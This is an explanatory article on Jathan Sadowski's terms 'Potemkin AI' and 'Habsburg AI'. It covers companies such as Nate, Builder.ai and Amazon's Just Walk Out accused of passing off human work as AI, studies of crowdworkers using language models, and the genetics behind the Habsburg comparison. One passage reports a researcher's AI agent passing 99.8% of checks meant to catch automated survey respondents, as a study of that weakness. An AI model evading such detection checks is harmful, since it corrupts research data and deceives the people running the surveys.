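# "Potemkin AI" and "Habsburg AI", two terms coined by Jathan Sadowski

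## The 2018 essay on Potemkin AI

Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, coined two terms that critics of artificial intelligence (AI) use for different faults. "Potemkin AI", from 2018, means a system that its makers present as automated while people do the work out of sight. "Habsburg AI", from 2023, means a model trained so heavily on other models' output that it degrades, much as inbreeding weakens a dynasty.

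Sadowski studies the political economy of technology, meaning how profit and power shape the machines people build and who gains from them. His profile at Monash University lists a doctorate from Arizona State University, research on insurance technology and climate risk, and two books, *Too Smart* (2020) and *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025). With the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. he hosts *This Machine Kills*, a weekly podcast on technology and political economy. Its makers call it "Agitprop against innovation and capital" on its Podfriend page, and its politics are far to the left. Episodes from the spring of 2026 deal with opposition to data centers, military contracts for AI and surveillance at borders. These politics matter to his vocabulary because he chooses words to indict a practice, and such words may fit their cases more loosely than a technical term would have to.

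Understanding either term requires some idea of how developers make an AI model. A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the result they want, and adjust the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In an early landmark described in e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, the Google Brain team trained a network in 2012 to recognize cats by feeding it masses of cat videos. Models of that kind classify their input, while generative models use the patterns in their training data to produce new material, such as text or pictures.

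AI systems rely on people's work at several stages. People write the texts and take the photographs used for training, and Casilli (2024) counts even this everyday activity as labor that goes largely unrecognized and underpaid. People may also have to label the material, for example by marking which pictures contain a cat. Tactical Tech's *Part 8. The Illusion of AI* describes platforms that send such tasks around the clock to workers across the world, mostly for a few cents each. People then check and correct the trained model's output, though Kirk complains that the machine gets the credit for the intelligence. Sometimes people do the task that customers believe software is doing. Sadowski's essay is mainly, but not only, about those people.

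### From automata to façades

Sadowski published the essay *Potemkin AI* in the online magazine Real Life on August 6, 2018. He begins with two eighteenth-century machines. In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled a life-size figure in a turban, seated behind a wooden cabinet, that played chess against human opponents. Before every exhibition he opened the cabinet to show spectators its gears and wheels. A chess master hid behind this machinery, then played the game from inside with magnets and levers. The figure became known as the Mechanical Turk. Many contemporaries came to suspect a hidden operator, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*.

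The other, older machine is a mechanical duck that the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s. It ate from the exhibitor's hand, then seemed to digest and excrete the food. Vaucanson claimed that a chemical laboratory in its stomach digested the food. People learned only after his death that the duck held two containers, one to catch the food and one that he had loaded with excrement in advance.

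Kempelen and Vaucanson both lied about their automata, but only Kempelen hid a worker inside. Sadowski can use both as examples because he introduces Potemkin AI broadly, as a way of building and presenting technical illusions that fool the public. His modern examples are narrower, since in all of them people did work credited to software. They include a service that turned voicemail into text and Facebook's assistant M. The label "Potemkin" refers to a false front, whatever is behind it. It comes from the Russian minister who, as the story goes, built fake villages to impress Empress Catherine II and hide the true state of the country.

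Sadowski distinguishes his term from "black box", which engineers use for a device whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose inner workings are hidden. An algorithm can become a black box because only a few experts understand its technical description, or because a company protects it as a trade secret. In both cases outsiders know they lack an explanation, whereas a Potemkin system gives them a false one. Kempelen, for example, opened his cabinet to show the gears inside. In Sadowski's view, the AI industry's marketing terms, such as "smart" and "deep learning", serve the same purpose as those gears by offering an apparent explanation that gives people a reason to stop asking questions.

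The distinction between a black box and a Potemkin system is the most useful one in the essay, and it has a practical implication for regulators that Sadowski doesn't develop. A regulator can demand to see inside a black box, but the same demand made of a Potemkin system may reveal only machinery and not the people doing the work. Asking who did a task, how long it took, and who paid for it would expose the deception.

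Sadowski names two main motives for passing off human labor as AI, profit and power, and treats others, such as fame, as secondary. A product that runs on human labor is hard to sell to venture capitalists, who hope to fund software that can serve many more customers at little extra cost. It also does little to convince the public that its owner is technically strong. He gives one long example of each motive.

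### Amazon and the motive of profit

Sadowski's example of Potemkin AI used for profit is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that Amazon named after Kempelen's automaton. Employers post small, routine jobs there, such as tagging a picture or filling in a survey, and a scattered workforce of hundreds of thousands does them. Sadowski cites a study that put the median wage at around $2 an hour. The platform's history fits his argument. According to Crawford (2021) in *Atlas of AI*, Amazon's own software could not reliably find duplicate product pages on its retail site, and after expensive failures the engineers brought in people to do the work. Amazon opened the marketplace in 2005, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the result "artificial artificial intelligence".

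On Sadowski's account, the platform sells cheap "intelligence" that lets companies grow quickly now, in the hope that software will one day take over the tasks. Investors have lost patience with AI before. In the mid-1970s enthusiasm collapsed and funding dried up, in what the field calls an "AI winter". Human workers who stand in for the missing software help to delay another one. Sadowski also wrote in 2018 that even dull clickwork was still too advanced for machines. That claim has dated badly, since current models can tag pictures and transcribe speech. His commercial argument still holds, because it depends only on a gap between what a company sells and what its software can do at the time.

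Sadowski himself raises an obvious problem with using Amazon's platform as the leading example of Potemkin AI. He has just defined the term as involving deception, yet Amazon openly sells access to human workers, and the platform's name refers to a man in a box.

His answer rests on the work of Lilly Irani, a scholar of digital labor. Irani argues that the platform turns hiring people into a technical operation. A programmer sends tasks and receives results, much like calling a function in code, and never has to meet, interview or even think about a worker. The design, in Irani's words, "limits the visibility of workers, rendering them as a tool". Sadowski argues that Amazon's interface gives customers, who are glad to have it, an impression similar to the one Kempelen created, without Amazon having to claim, as Kempelen did, that the machine works by itself. Irani adds that the arrangement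 supports AI ideologically as well as technically, because people simulate the computing power that the industry has promised.

There is some independent support for this in Crawford, who quotes a team of crowdwork researchers who found that clients expect cheap and frictionless results, as if from "a vast computer without living expenses". She also cites an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries, which found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage. It may make little difference to these workers whether the client was lied to or merely found it convenient to forget. Their pay and anonymity are the same either way, which is the best reason for putting the two practices under one name.

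Covering both cases makes the term less precise. Whether a company lied in saying that software does the work is a question of fact, which can be checked against its payroll or with its staff. Whether a company designed its workers out of sight is a matter of interpretation, because reasonable people can disagree about how much an interface makes its users forget. A lie first cheats investors and customers, while an interface like Amazon's mostly harms the workers, whose clients already knew about them. Disclosure would end Kempelen's trick, but Amazon has disclosed everything and wages on its platform are still low. If the term includes Amazon, it is also hard to say which AI products it excludes, because a great many depend on data labeled by people whom users never see. Readers therefore have to work out each time whether a writer who uses "Potemkin AI" is alleging a false statement or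 objecting to a way of organizing work.

### Chinese policing and the motive of power

Sadowski's second long example is police surveillance in China. He describes cameras at busy intersections that identify jaywalkers, display their details on a public screen and text them a fine. He doubts that the system was as automatic as it looked, citing a passage near the end of a New York Times article from the time. The passage describes a "digital patchwork" in which many files were still on paper or in spreadsheets that did not match. Teams sorted photographs and data by hand in systems that the police hoped AI would one day run. The authorities, usually silent about security, were campaigning to persuade the public that the high-tech security state already existed.

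People who think that a tireless machine watches every camera will behave as if it did. They would be less careful if they pictured a few officers who get tired, take breaks and make mistakes. Sadowski argues that, for controlling behaviour, it hardly matters whether the AI is real, so long as people believe in it. He compares this with the panopticon, a model prison in which guards in a central tower can watch the cells around them. Coincidentally, the panopticon has a link to Potemkin that the essay doesn't mention. It grew out of an "inspection house" for supervising workers, which, as Crawford recounts, the engineer Samuel Bentham designed in the 1780s while working for the same Prince Potemkin.

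This is a clearer case of deception than Amazon's, since the public was getting a false picture, but it is weaker evidence. The newspaper passage shows that people did work the police wanted to automate, and that officials exaggerated. It does not specifically mention the jaywalking cameras, so Sadowski's doubt about them is an inference. Nor does it show that anyone in China changed their behavior because of the campaign, and the whole argument about power depends on that. Such a change is plausible, but the essay supports it only with an analogy. A police force could also later replace its photo sorters with working software, and the public would have been trained to accept the system before it existed. Sadowski seems to have this in mind when he calls Potemkin AI a placeholder that gets people used to an application in advance.

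Sadowski credits researchers who gradually improve the technology, and he does not claim that all AI is fake. He writes that the trouble lies less with AI itself than with the hype and the aims that drive it. He does not blame only a few bad companies, because all of them face pressure to impress investors.

### Neighboring terms and later use

Two other terms cover much of the same ground. The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor proposed "fauxtomation", also in 2018. In *The Automation Charade*, she uses it for automation that gets more credit than it deserves while the people who keep it going get less. She is concerned with wages, because employers can pay little to workers who believe that machines are about to replace them. Some of her examples involve no hidden workers. At a supermarket self-checkout, for instance, customers do the cashier's work in plain view and without pay. "Ghost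 work", from a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, refers to the labor itself and doesn't imply fakery. The Social Science Research Council describes it as short, on-demand tasks that people around the world do through platforms like Amazon's. A company can use ghost work and say so openly. Sadowski's term is about how the technology is presented, and it applies most clearly when a seller has told buyers something untrue.

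Writers have rarely distinguished between the three. Soon after publishing Sadowski's essay, Real Life used his phrase in *Plausible Disavowal*, a piece on AI art prompted by the sale at Christie's of a computer-generated portrait for $432,500. A group of French students had made the portrait with code adapted from the work of another programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money, and they credited the algorithm as the artist. The magazine called this a variant of fauxtomation and Potemkin AI. The description fits only loosely, because a generative model did produce the image, and the story left out the work of the people who wrote the code and picked the results.

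The podcast This Machine Kills began after the essay appeared. Sadowski and Ongweso devoted an episode to the term, *61. Potemkin AI*, on April 17, 2021. They released it to paying subscribers and made it free that July. The show notes refer to one critical concept, "whether we call it Potemkin AI, fauxtomation, or ghost work", so by then Sadowski had stopped insisting on the differences between the terms.

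Crawford's book, also from 2021, probably did more to spread the phrase in academic writing. It has a section titled "Potemkin AI and the Mechanical Turks". Crawford offers a charitable reading missing from the 2018 essay, that a façade may be an honest demonstration of what a product could do once it is finished. The less charitable reading is that vendors deceive people to claim a place in a lucrative market. But Crawford also stretches the term by applying it to a self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel, whom any passer-by can see.

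Crawford does not name Sadowski in the main text of that section, but credits him in the endnotes, which cite his essay. The credit was easy to miss, and Jansen and Pooley, in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, a review of Crawford's book and another, wrote of "what Crawford calls Potemkin AI systems".

The writer Kelly Pendergrast objected to the whole family of terms. In *Performing Automation* (2022), she recalls Wilbur, a robot coyote that brought pizza to tables in a South Dakota restaurant in the 1990s. A teenage employee behind a one-way mirror steered him and spoke his lines. Pendergrast argues that calling this fauxtomation overstates the fakery, because the customers were happy to play along, as people do with an actor who plays a doctor on television. Her objection is fair for restaurants and stage shows, and it weakens any account in which the public is always deceived. It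 has less force where people never agreed to watch a performance, as at a Chinese intersection.

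## Companies accused of passing off human work as AI

The clearest later case of Potemkin AI is Nate, a shopping app whose founder, US authorities say, deceived investors. Albert Saniger started the company in 2018 to spare online shoppers the checkout process. A user who found sneakers on a retailer's site would open the app and press "buy", and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details, and confirm the order. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, filed a parallel civil suit.

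### Nate

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it was never able to complete purchases reliably.

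The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that when an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to step in, he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the most important sites. His answer excluded problems such as declined cards and assumed a user base representative of the whole world, so he might defend it as an estimate of what the software could do, but the other allegations are harder to defend. According to the complaint, engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders staff were to complete promptly. He also kept most employees from seeing the automation figures, which he called a trade secret. In June 2021 an employee told him in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed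 a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

The share of purchases completed by people began to fall only that autumn. Saniger had his engineers write bots before the holiday season, simple programs that could buy only from sites they had been trained on. He had earlier assured investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots". The news site The Information questioned the company's AI in June 2022. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Its investors lost nearly all of the more than $42 million they had put in.

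Even after that article appeared, Saniger allegedly maintained that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labeling, training and certain "edge cases", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and a court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 both cases were at an early stage, with a status conference in the criminal case scheduled for November 5. Lawyers are watching because a trial would be the first full test of a charge of "AI washing", or making false and exaggerated claims about a product's AI. Earlier SEC cases over AI washing mostly ended in settlements.

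### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at $1.5 billion, sold custom apps and websites. After it collapsed in the spring of 2025, a story spread that its AI, Natasha, was actually 700 engineers in India. The Financial Times traced the story to a post on X by a crypto enthusiast with no record as a reporter. A finance writer shared it with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and news outlets picked it up from there. The Pragmatic Engineer, which had repeated the claim, spoke to former employees and published a correction, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*.

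They described a working product. About 15 engineers had built Natasha's code generator, which used the commercial language models GPT and Claude to plan and write code, and submitted the code only if it passed a set of tests. Separately, the company used 500 to 1,000 developers from outsourcing firms in countries such as Vietnam, Romania and India to build customers' apps. These developers are probably the source of the number 700. Builder.ai had not hidden them, since in its 2021 marketing Natasha promised to build each app with "my network of geeks".

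The former engineers fear for their careers, so they have a motive to defend their work. But The Pragmatic Engineer also makes an argument that does not rely on their testimony. A programmer might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a customer's request, so no customer would mistake the programmer for software. If the company had offered bonuses for answers within three minutes, programmers in 2024 would have used a language model, which the company could have used without hiring them.

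This clears Builder.ai only of the 2024 version of the charge. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated its AI and relied on human engineers for most of the work. At the time, the company used the phrase "human-assisted AI", which could describe almost any mix of human work and software.

The allegations behind Builder.ai's collapse are mainly about money. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to around $55 million, and its 2023 figure from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Lenders seized most of its remaining funds. Its US bankruptcy filing listed liabilities of up to $100 million and assets of less than $10 million, according to BusinessCloud. In August 2025, FBI officers served the former finance chief with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg's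 *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes allegations in India that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, received millions of dollars in laundered funds. Duggal has denied wrongdoing. If the accounting allegations are right, the company misled lenders and investors about its sales, and the popular story about fake AI drew attention away from this more ordinary deception.

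### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers leave a shop without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors track what they pick up, and Amazon charges them afterwards. When Amazon presented its first such shop in 2016, it credited computer vision, sensors and deep learning. The Information later reported, citing a person who had worked on the technology, that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was 50. More than 1,000 people in India worked on checking and labeling the video. The figures became widely known in April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its US Fresh supermarkets.

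Amazon disputed the report. Dilip Kumar, the executive in charge, wrote that month that nobody watched shoppers live and that software produced the receipts. Amazon said the reviewers mostly labeled video to improve the model and confirmed purchases only in a small minority of visits, when the software's result was uncertain.

These accounts are closer than they look, because an employee who labels video of a past sale has reviewed that sale, whether or not the customer's receipt depended on it. The important figure is the share of receipts that people completed or corrected before Amazon charged the customer. Amazon did not give that figure in its reply, and the 70% figure, which rests on one unnamed source, does not measure it. Shoppers probably got the right bill in any case, but they were more likely to be wrong about who might see the footage of them. In January 2026 Amazon announced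 that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops, though it continues to supply the system to other businesses.

### Waymo's remote agents

Sadowski's list of Potemkin systems in Real Life also includes driverless cars, which he says use "remote-driving and human drivers disguised as seats". The disguised drivers were almost certainly those in a 2017 Virginia Tech experiment, where researchers hid a driver in a seat costume to see how pedestrians reacted to an apparently empty van. The deception was for research, not to sell a car. The accusation of remote driving is more serious, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best documented case for testing it.

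In May 2024, Waymo publicly explained how people help its cars remotely. When a car encounters something confusing, such as cones across a lane, it can send a question to a human agent, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car's software can reject the suggestion and keeps control of the driving. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, repeated that agents gave guidance and did not drive. Questioned by Senator Ed Markey, he also disclosed that some agents worked in the Philippines. Markey objected for safety and security reasons. Waymo then told him that about 70 agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

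That is roughly one agent for every 40 cars, far too few for people to be doing the driving. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also suggests that the cars mostly drive themselves, though they still depend on people. When traffic lights went dark, many Waymo cars stopped in the street. The company explained that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes sent a request for an agent to confirm. The requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and the stopped cars blocked traffic. Waymo had not told passengers that no human was involved, although any who thought so were mistaken.

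### Is human fallback ordinary engineering?

| Case | Core task or exceptions? | Did buyers know? | Did the human share fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate (as alleged) | Core task | No | Only after bots arrived in late 2021 |
| Builder.ai | Core task, alongside a code generator | Yes, in general terms | Unclear |
| Just Walk Out | Disputed | Not clearly before 2024 | Unclear; far above target in 2022 |
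| Waymo | Exceptions | Yes, but not that some agents were abroad | Unclear; few agents per car by 2026 |

Many engineers would object to grouping these companies together. Object-recognition models usually produce a confidence score with each answer. Developers accept answers that score above a chosen threshold and send the rest to a person. That person's answers are used to train the next version, so fewer cases should need a person over time. Some developers have people do the whole job at first, to learn what customers want before writing the software. On this view, having people behind an AI product is a sign of care, and a term that suggests fakery discourages companies from using them.

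Waymo's service supports the engineers' objection. Its customers are safer because its cars can get human help in confusing situations, and calling the service Potemkin AI would give a false idea of how it works. But Nate shows why the objection cannot settle a case by itself. Saniger gave the engineers' defense almost word for word when he spoke of humans in the loop for edge cases. Whether that was honest depends on how many cases humans handled, and prosecutors say they handled nearly all of them.

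Relying heavily on human workers would not have been fraud either if Saniger had disclosed it. The robot maker 1X disclosed its use of human operators in October 2025, when it began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid robot. It told buyers that a company employee could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, seeing into the home through its cameras. In a demonstration for The Wall Street Journal, a person controlled the robot during every task.

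US regulators already treat false statements about a company's technology as the violation. Quinn Emanuel groups the Nate case with others, including Theranos, a blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified commercial machines while crediting its own device. Nate allegedly hid workers rather than equipment, but the SEC made the same complaint against both companies, that investors had paid for a capability the company did not have. The difference between automation and human labor matters to investors because a company that relies on a call center has to hire more people as orders grow.

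Defenders of Sadowski's term can reply that customers can lose privacy even when people do little of the work. His essay mentions developers of email apps who had people read users' private messages. A user whose message was read has lost privacy even if software handled the other 99%. The same applies to a shopper on video, or to a Nate user whose billing details went to a contractor. A company that uses people only for exceptions should therefore still tell its customers what those people can see.

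The workers gain less from disclosure, as on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The charges against Saniger concern what he told investors, and the contractors in the Philippines appear in them only as evidence. If he had described the call center accurately in every pitch, its staff would have had the same jobs on the same terms. The engineering objection fails here, because a practice can be normal even if a company mistreats the people who carry it out. But a complaint about how workers are treated is a complaint about ghost work, and it is clearer under that name. "Potemkin AI" fits Nate if the charges are true, and Just Walk Out only if The Information's account is closer to the truth than Amazon's.

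### Crowd workers who use AI

Within five years of Sadowski's essay, software could do some of the clickwork he had thought it could not. In a 2023 study, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. Workers who are paid a fixed sum per task have an obvious reason to let such a program do the work.

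Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested whether workers were doing this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose title adds a word to Jeff Bezos's description of the platform. They hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers. To detect machine-written text, they trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and summaries written by ChatGPT. They also recorded keystrokes to see who had typed a summary and who had pasted it in. Using both methods, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

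The sample was small, and language models are especially good at summarizing, so the range should not be read as a rate for the whole platform. But a larger, later study makes it look plausible. Veselovsky and other colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers on Prolific, a rival platform that many academics use, used a model for summaries when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. Workers asked not to use a model left out more of the essential information, so a client who wants human text may have to accept lower quality.

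Surveys have the same problem. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of the Prolific participants they asked admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. His result does not show how often anyone exploits this weakness.

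These cases reverse Kempelen's trick, since a machine does work that the client believes a person is doing. The client pays for human judgment but gets synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model. A developer who buys such work to train a new model may unknowingly be training it on an older model's output.

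## How Habsburg AI was coined and spread

Sadowski had already described a model trained this way in a February 2023 tweet. He wrote that he had coined the term "Habsburg AI" on his podcast for a system "so heavily trained on the outputs of other generative AI's" that it turns into "an inbred mutant, likely with exaggerated, grotesque features". He placed the term in "the lineage of Potemkin AI" and said it "needs its own essay". The full tweet appears in *‘Habsburg AI’*, an April 2026 essay on Making Science Public, a blog that often discusses metaphors for AI.

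The two terms are less alike than the tweet suggests. A Potemkin system misleads people about who does the work, while a Habsburg model may perform badly even if its maker describes it honestly. Both terms reflect a view that AI needs more labor or training data from people than its sellers like to admit.

### The podcast and Ted Chiang's essay

Sadowski did not say in the tweet which episode he meant. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast This Machine Kills* has descriptions of most episodes from that February, and none mentions the Habsburgs. Episode 232, from February 15, is a plausible candidate because Sadowski and Ongweso ended it with a new essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. But they had also talked about ChatGPT in the February 10 episode.

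Chiang had come close to the same idea by comparing ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image format that keeps files small by discarding detail, which the computer estimates when it displays the picture. As Willison (2023) summarized the analogy in the blog post *9th February 2023*, ChatGPT compresses a vast amount of information in a similar way and fills the gaps with grammatical text. Chiang then asked what would happen if people filled the web with such text. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a short note by Gustafson that reuses Chiang's title, compares the result to a photocopy of a photocopy. Chiang also predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the training data for its next model, GPT-4.

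Others were therefore raising the same worry that month, and Sadowski mainly contributed the name. He also changed the analogy. A photocopy of a photocopy gets fainter all over, but Sadowski expected some features to grow out of proportion.

### Later statements

Sadowski developed the idea in interviews. In August 2024, shortly after *Nature* published a much-discussed paper on models trained on their own output, he told the news agency AFP that the term had "aged very well". *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?* (Boyle, 2024) also quotes him as saying that the open question for researchers and companies is "how much synthetic data is too much".

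Eighteen months later he still had no answer. "We don't know the tipping point yet", he told Heuer in *Poisoning the AI well*, an article for the private bank LGT. (OWAD's *Habsburg AI*, an entry in an English vocabulary newsletter, dates the article to March 20, 2026.) By then he was also defining the term differently, as the creation of models by "incestuous methods", in which developers train one model on the output of others instead of data from people. He said such models have "a higher chance" of exaggerated features and other weaknesses.

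In 2023 "Habsburg AI" meant a model that its training had already damaged, while the 2026 definition covered any model made in a certain way, with damage only a risk. A model that learned entirely from another model's answers and works well would be a Habsburg AI only under the later definition. The earlier definition is safer to use because the later one lets a critic call a good model inbred.

Sadowski also told Heuer why he distrusts reassurances from the industry. He conceded that companies may have "secret knowledge about advancements in synthetic data", but said they also need to play the problem down so that investors don't fear a slowdown in the AI boom. He had pointed to the same profit motive in his 2018 essay. This motive is a good reason to check what companies say about their data, but it can't show that they are wrong, because a company that had solved the problem would also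 want to reassure its investors.

### From a tweet to the newspapers

In August 2023 a popular link blog reposted Sadowski's definition. The technology writer Ed Zitron adopted and altered it in 2024. Zitron, whom Making Science Public quotes at length, expected a Habsburg AI to become "increasingly more generic and empty" as its training data grew more alike, until it produced only bland business prose. This is nearly the opposite of the grotesque mutant in Sadowski's tweet, so readers who know the term from Zitron will look for different flaws from those who know it from the tweet.

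AFP's article of August 5, 2024 brought the term to a general audience, since other outlets, including France 24, carry the agency's reports. The technology site Futurism used the term the same month.

The artist Martin Disley made both sets of symptoms visible in *Habsburg AI Portrait Studies*. He wrote software that repeatedly retrains an image generator on its own pictures. He wanted to study the style of Midjourney, a commercial generator, but its model is not open to researchers, so he used an open-source imitation of version 5. He asked it for portraits of men and women. With each round of retraining, the range of pictures narrowed toward the model's average, according to CVF Art's *Habsburg AI Portrait Studies*. That average had its own style, which became a caricature as everything else disappeared, so the model became both more generic and more grotesque.

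Disley printed two of the portraits on cloth banners in 2024, in frames that make them seem to sag under their own weight, and showed an animation at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in 2025. The images help explain model collapse, but they don't show what a model would produce after ordinary training on a web that contains some AI pictures, because Disley set out to make the model collapse, chose the final images from hundreds of candidates and retouched them.

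By the summer of 2026 the phrase had reached the Polish press, where it was no longer attributed to Sadowski. On June 23 the daily Rzeczpospolita put "AI Habsburgów" in a headline. In the article, *AI staje się coraz głupsza?* (2026), Michał Grega, who runs the company Aiseemo, describes it as one of the terms used in the industry. Five days later Petryszyn (2026) covered the story for the gaming site gram.pl in *Modele AI karmione treściami AI. Eksperci ostrzegają przed kanibalizacją*. He wrote that on the most pessimistic view half the content of the English-language internet may come from AI, and that the Habsburg stage may therefore be arriving. Rzeczpospolita had given that estimate only for articles, and had also mentioned lower ones. A large share of AI text on the web does not prove that models have suffered from it. In the Rzeczpospolita article, the analyst Marek Jeleśniański said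 it was hard to regard current models as worse than earlier ones.

Sadowski says the term originated on the podcast, but the podcast probably did little to spread it. Making Science Public and OWAD both trace it to the tweet, which was easy to copy because it defined the term in one sentence. AFP did the most to spread the term beyond people who follow technology criticism, but it still did not become widely known. The blogger at Making Science Public had been collecting metaphors for AI for some time and had never heard of this one until a reader asked about it.

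### What happened to the Habsburgs

The comparison depends on the history of the Spanish Habsburgs, who ruled from 1516 to 1700 and married relatives to keep their inheritance in the family. Nine of their kings' eleven marriages were between third cousins or closer relatives. In *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty*, the geneticists Alvarez, Ceballos and Quinteiro (2009) reconstructed a family tree of more than 3,000 people over 16 generations and used it to calculate each king's inbreeding coefficient.

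People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The inbreeding coefficient is the probability that, at any given place in the genome, both copies descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. For parents with no other family ties, it is 0.0625 in the child of first cousins, 0.125 in the child of an uncle and niece, and 0.25 in the child of a brother and sister. It was 0.025 for Philip I, who founded the Spanish Habsburg dynasty, and 0.254 for Charles II, its last king.

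Charles's parents were uncle and niece, which alone might be expected to give him half that figure. The rest came from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. *QuickPed*, a paper on a tool for analyzing family trees, lists nine kinds of kinship between his parents, who were also first cousins once removed and third cousins several times over.

Inbreeding does harm mainly through recessive genes. A faulty recessive gene has no effect on a person who also has a working copy. Close relatives are likely to carry the same faulty genes, so their children more often inherit two bad copies. Half of the 34 children born to the Spanish royal families between 1527 and 1661 died before the age of ten. Across the eight families that Alvarez and colleagues compared, children who were more inbred were less likely to reach that age. Charles could barely stand in his last years and had no children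 with either of his two wives. Two rare recessive disorders would explain most of his symptoms, but Alvarez and colleagues call this diagnosis highly speculative.

The Habsburg jaw, the most obvious source for Sadowski's "exaggerated, grotesque features", has a less certain link to inbreeding. Scientists had attributed jutting lower jaws to a dominant gene. One copy of such a gene is enough to take effect, so the jaw could have passed down the family without inbreeding. For *Is the “Habsburg jaw” related to inbreeding?*, Vilas, Ceballos and colleagues (2019) had ten surgeons look for signs of facial deformity in 66 portraits of 15 Habsburgs. The more inbred members tended to have a more pronounced jaw, which suggests that recessive genes were responsible. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Vilas and colleagues could not rule out chance with so few people, but they thought it unlikely.

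### How well the comparison holds

Training a model on another model's output resembles the Habsburgs' inbreeding in two ways. The first is the loss of diversity. An inbred child has fewer different gene variants than other children, and a model trained on another model's output is trained on fewer unusual cases than one trained on material from people. The second is that nothing new comes in from outside. Relatives can only pass on what their common ancestors had, and a model's output cannot restore facts or styles that the model never learned.

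The motives are also similar, which suits Sadowski's interest in political economy. A king might marry his niece to keep his lands together, and a company might use synthetic data because it is cheaper and more predictable than human work. In both cases the people in charge benefit early, and any damage shows up later.

The mechanism is different, however, because models have no recessive genes and no second copy of each fact to mask a faulty one. Sadowski's talk of mutants and "unexpected mutations" also fits the Habsburgs poorly, since inbreeding exposes faults that the family already carries and does not need new ones. It fits models better, because each model makes some errors of its own, which the next model can learn along with the inherited ones.

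Developers also have more freedom than a family line allows, since they can discard a new model they dislike, go back to the original data and start over. They can also inspect synthetic data and remove the worst of it before training. The rival comparison with mad cow disease, which farmers spread by feeding cattle the remains of other cattle, makes this filtering easier to understand because it suggests keeping bad material out of the feed. The Habsburg comparison instead suggests bringing new material in.

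Making Science Public objects that such images present "inevitable decay rather than a solvable engineering problem". The objection is fair to the popular version of the story, in which the family only ever gets worse. The real family tree is more encouraging. The coefficient fell from 0.218 in Philip III to 0.115 in his son, Philip IV. It could also differ enormously between children of the same father, as the calculations by Alvarez and colleagues for two kings show:

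| Father | Mother | Parents' kinship | Children's coefficient | Lived to ten, of those who survived the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip II | Elizabeth of Valois | Remote | 0.008 | 2 of 2 |
| Philip II | Anna of Austria | Uncle and niece | 0.218 | 1 of 5 |
| Philip IV | Elizabeth of Bourbon | Third cousins | 0.050 | 2 of 4 |
| Philip IV | Mariana of Austria | Uncle and niece | 0.254 | 2 of 5 |

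One marriage to a distant relative undid most of the inbreeding in the next generation, even though the father was himself inbred. There were far too few children to prove much about survival, which hardly differed between Philip IV's two families. Neither marriage gave the dynasty a lasting benefit, because Elizabeth of Valois left only daughters and Elizabeth of Bourbon's son died young. Each widowed king then married a niece.

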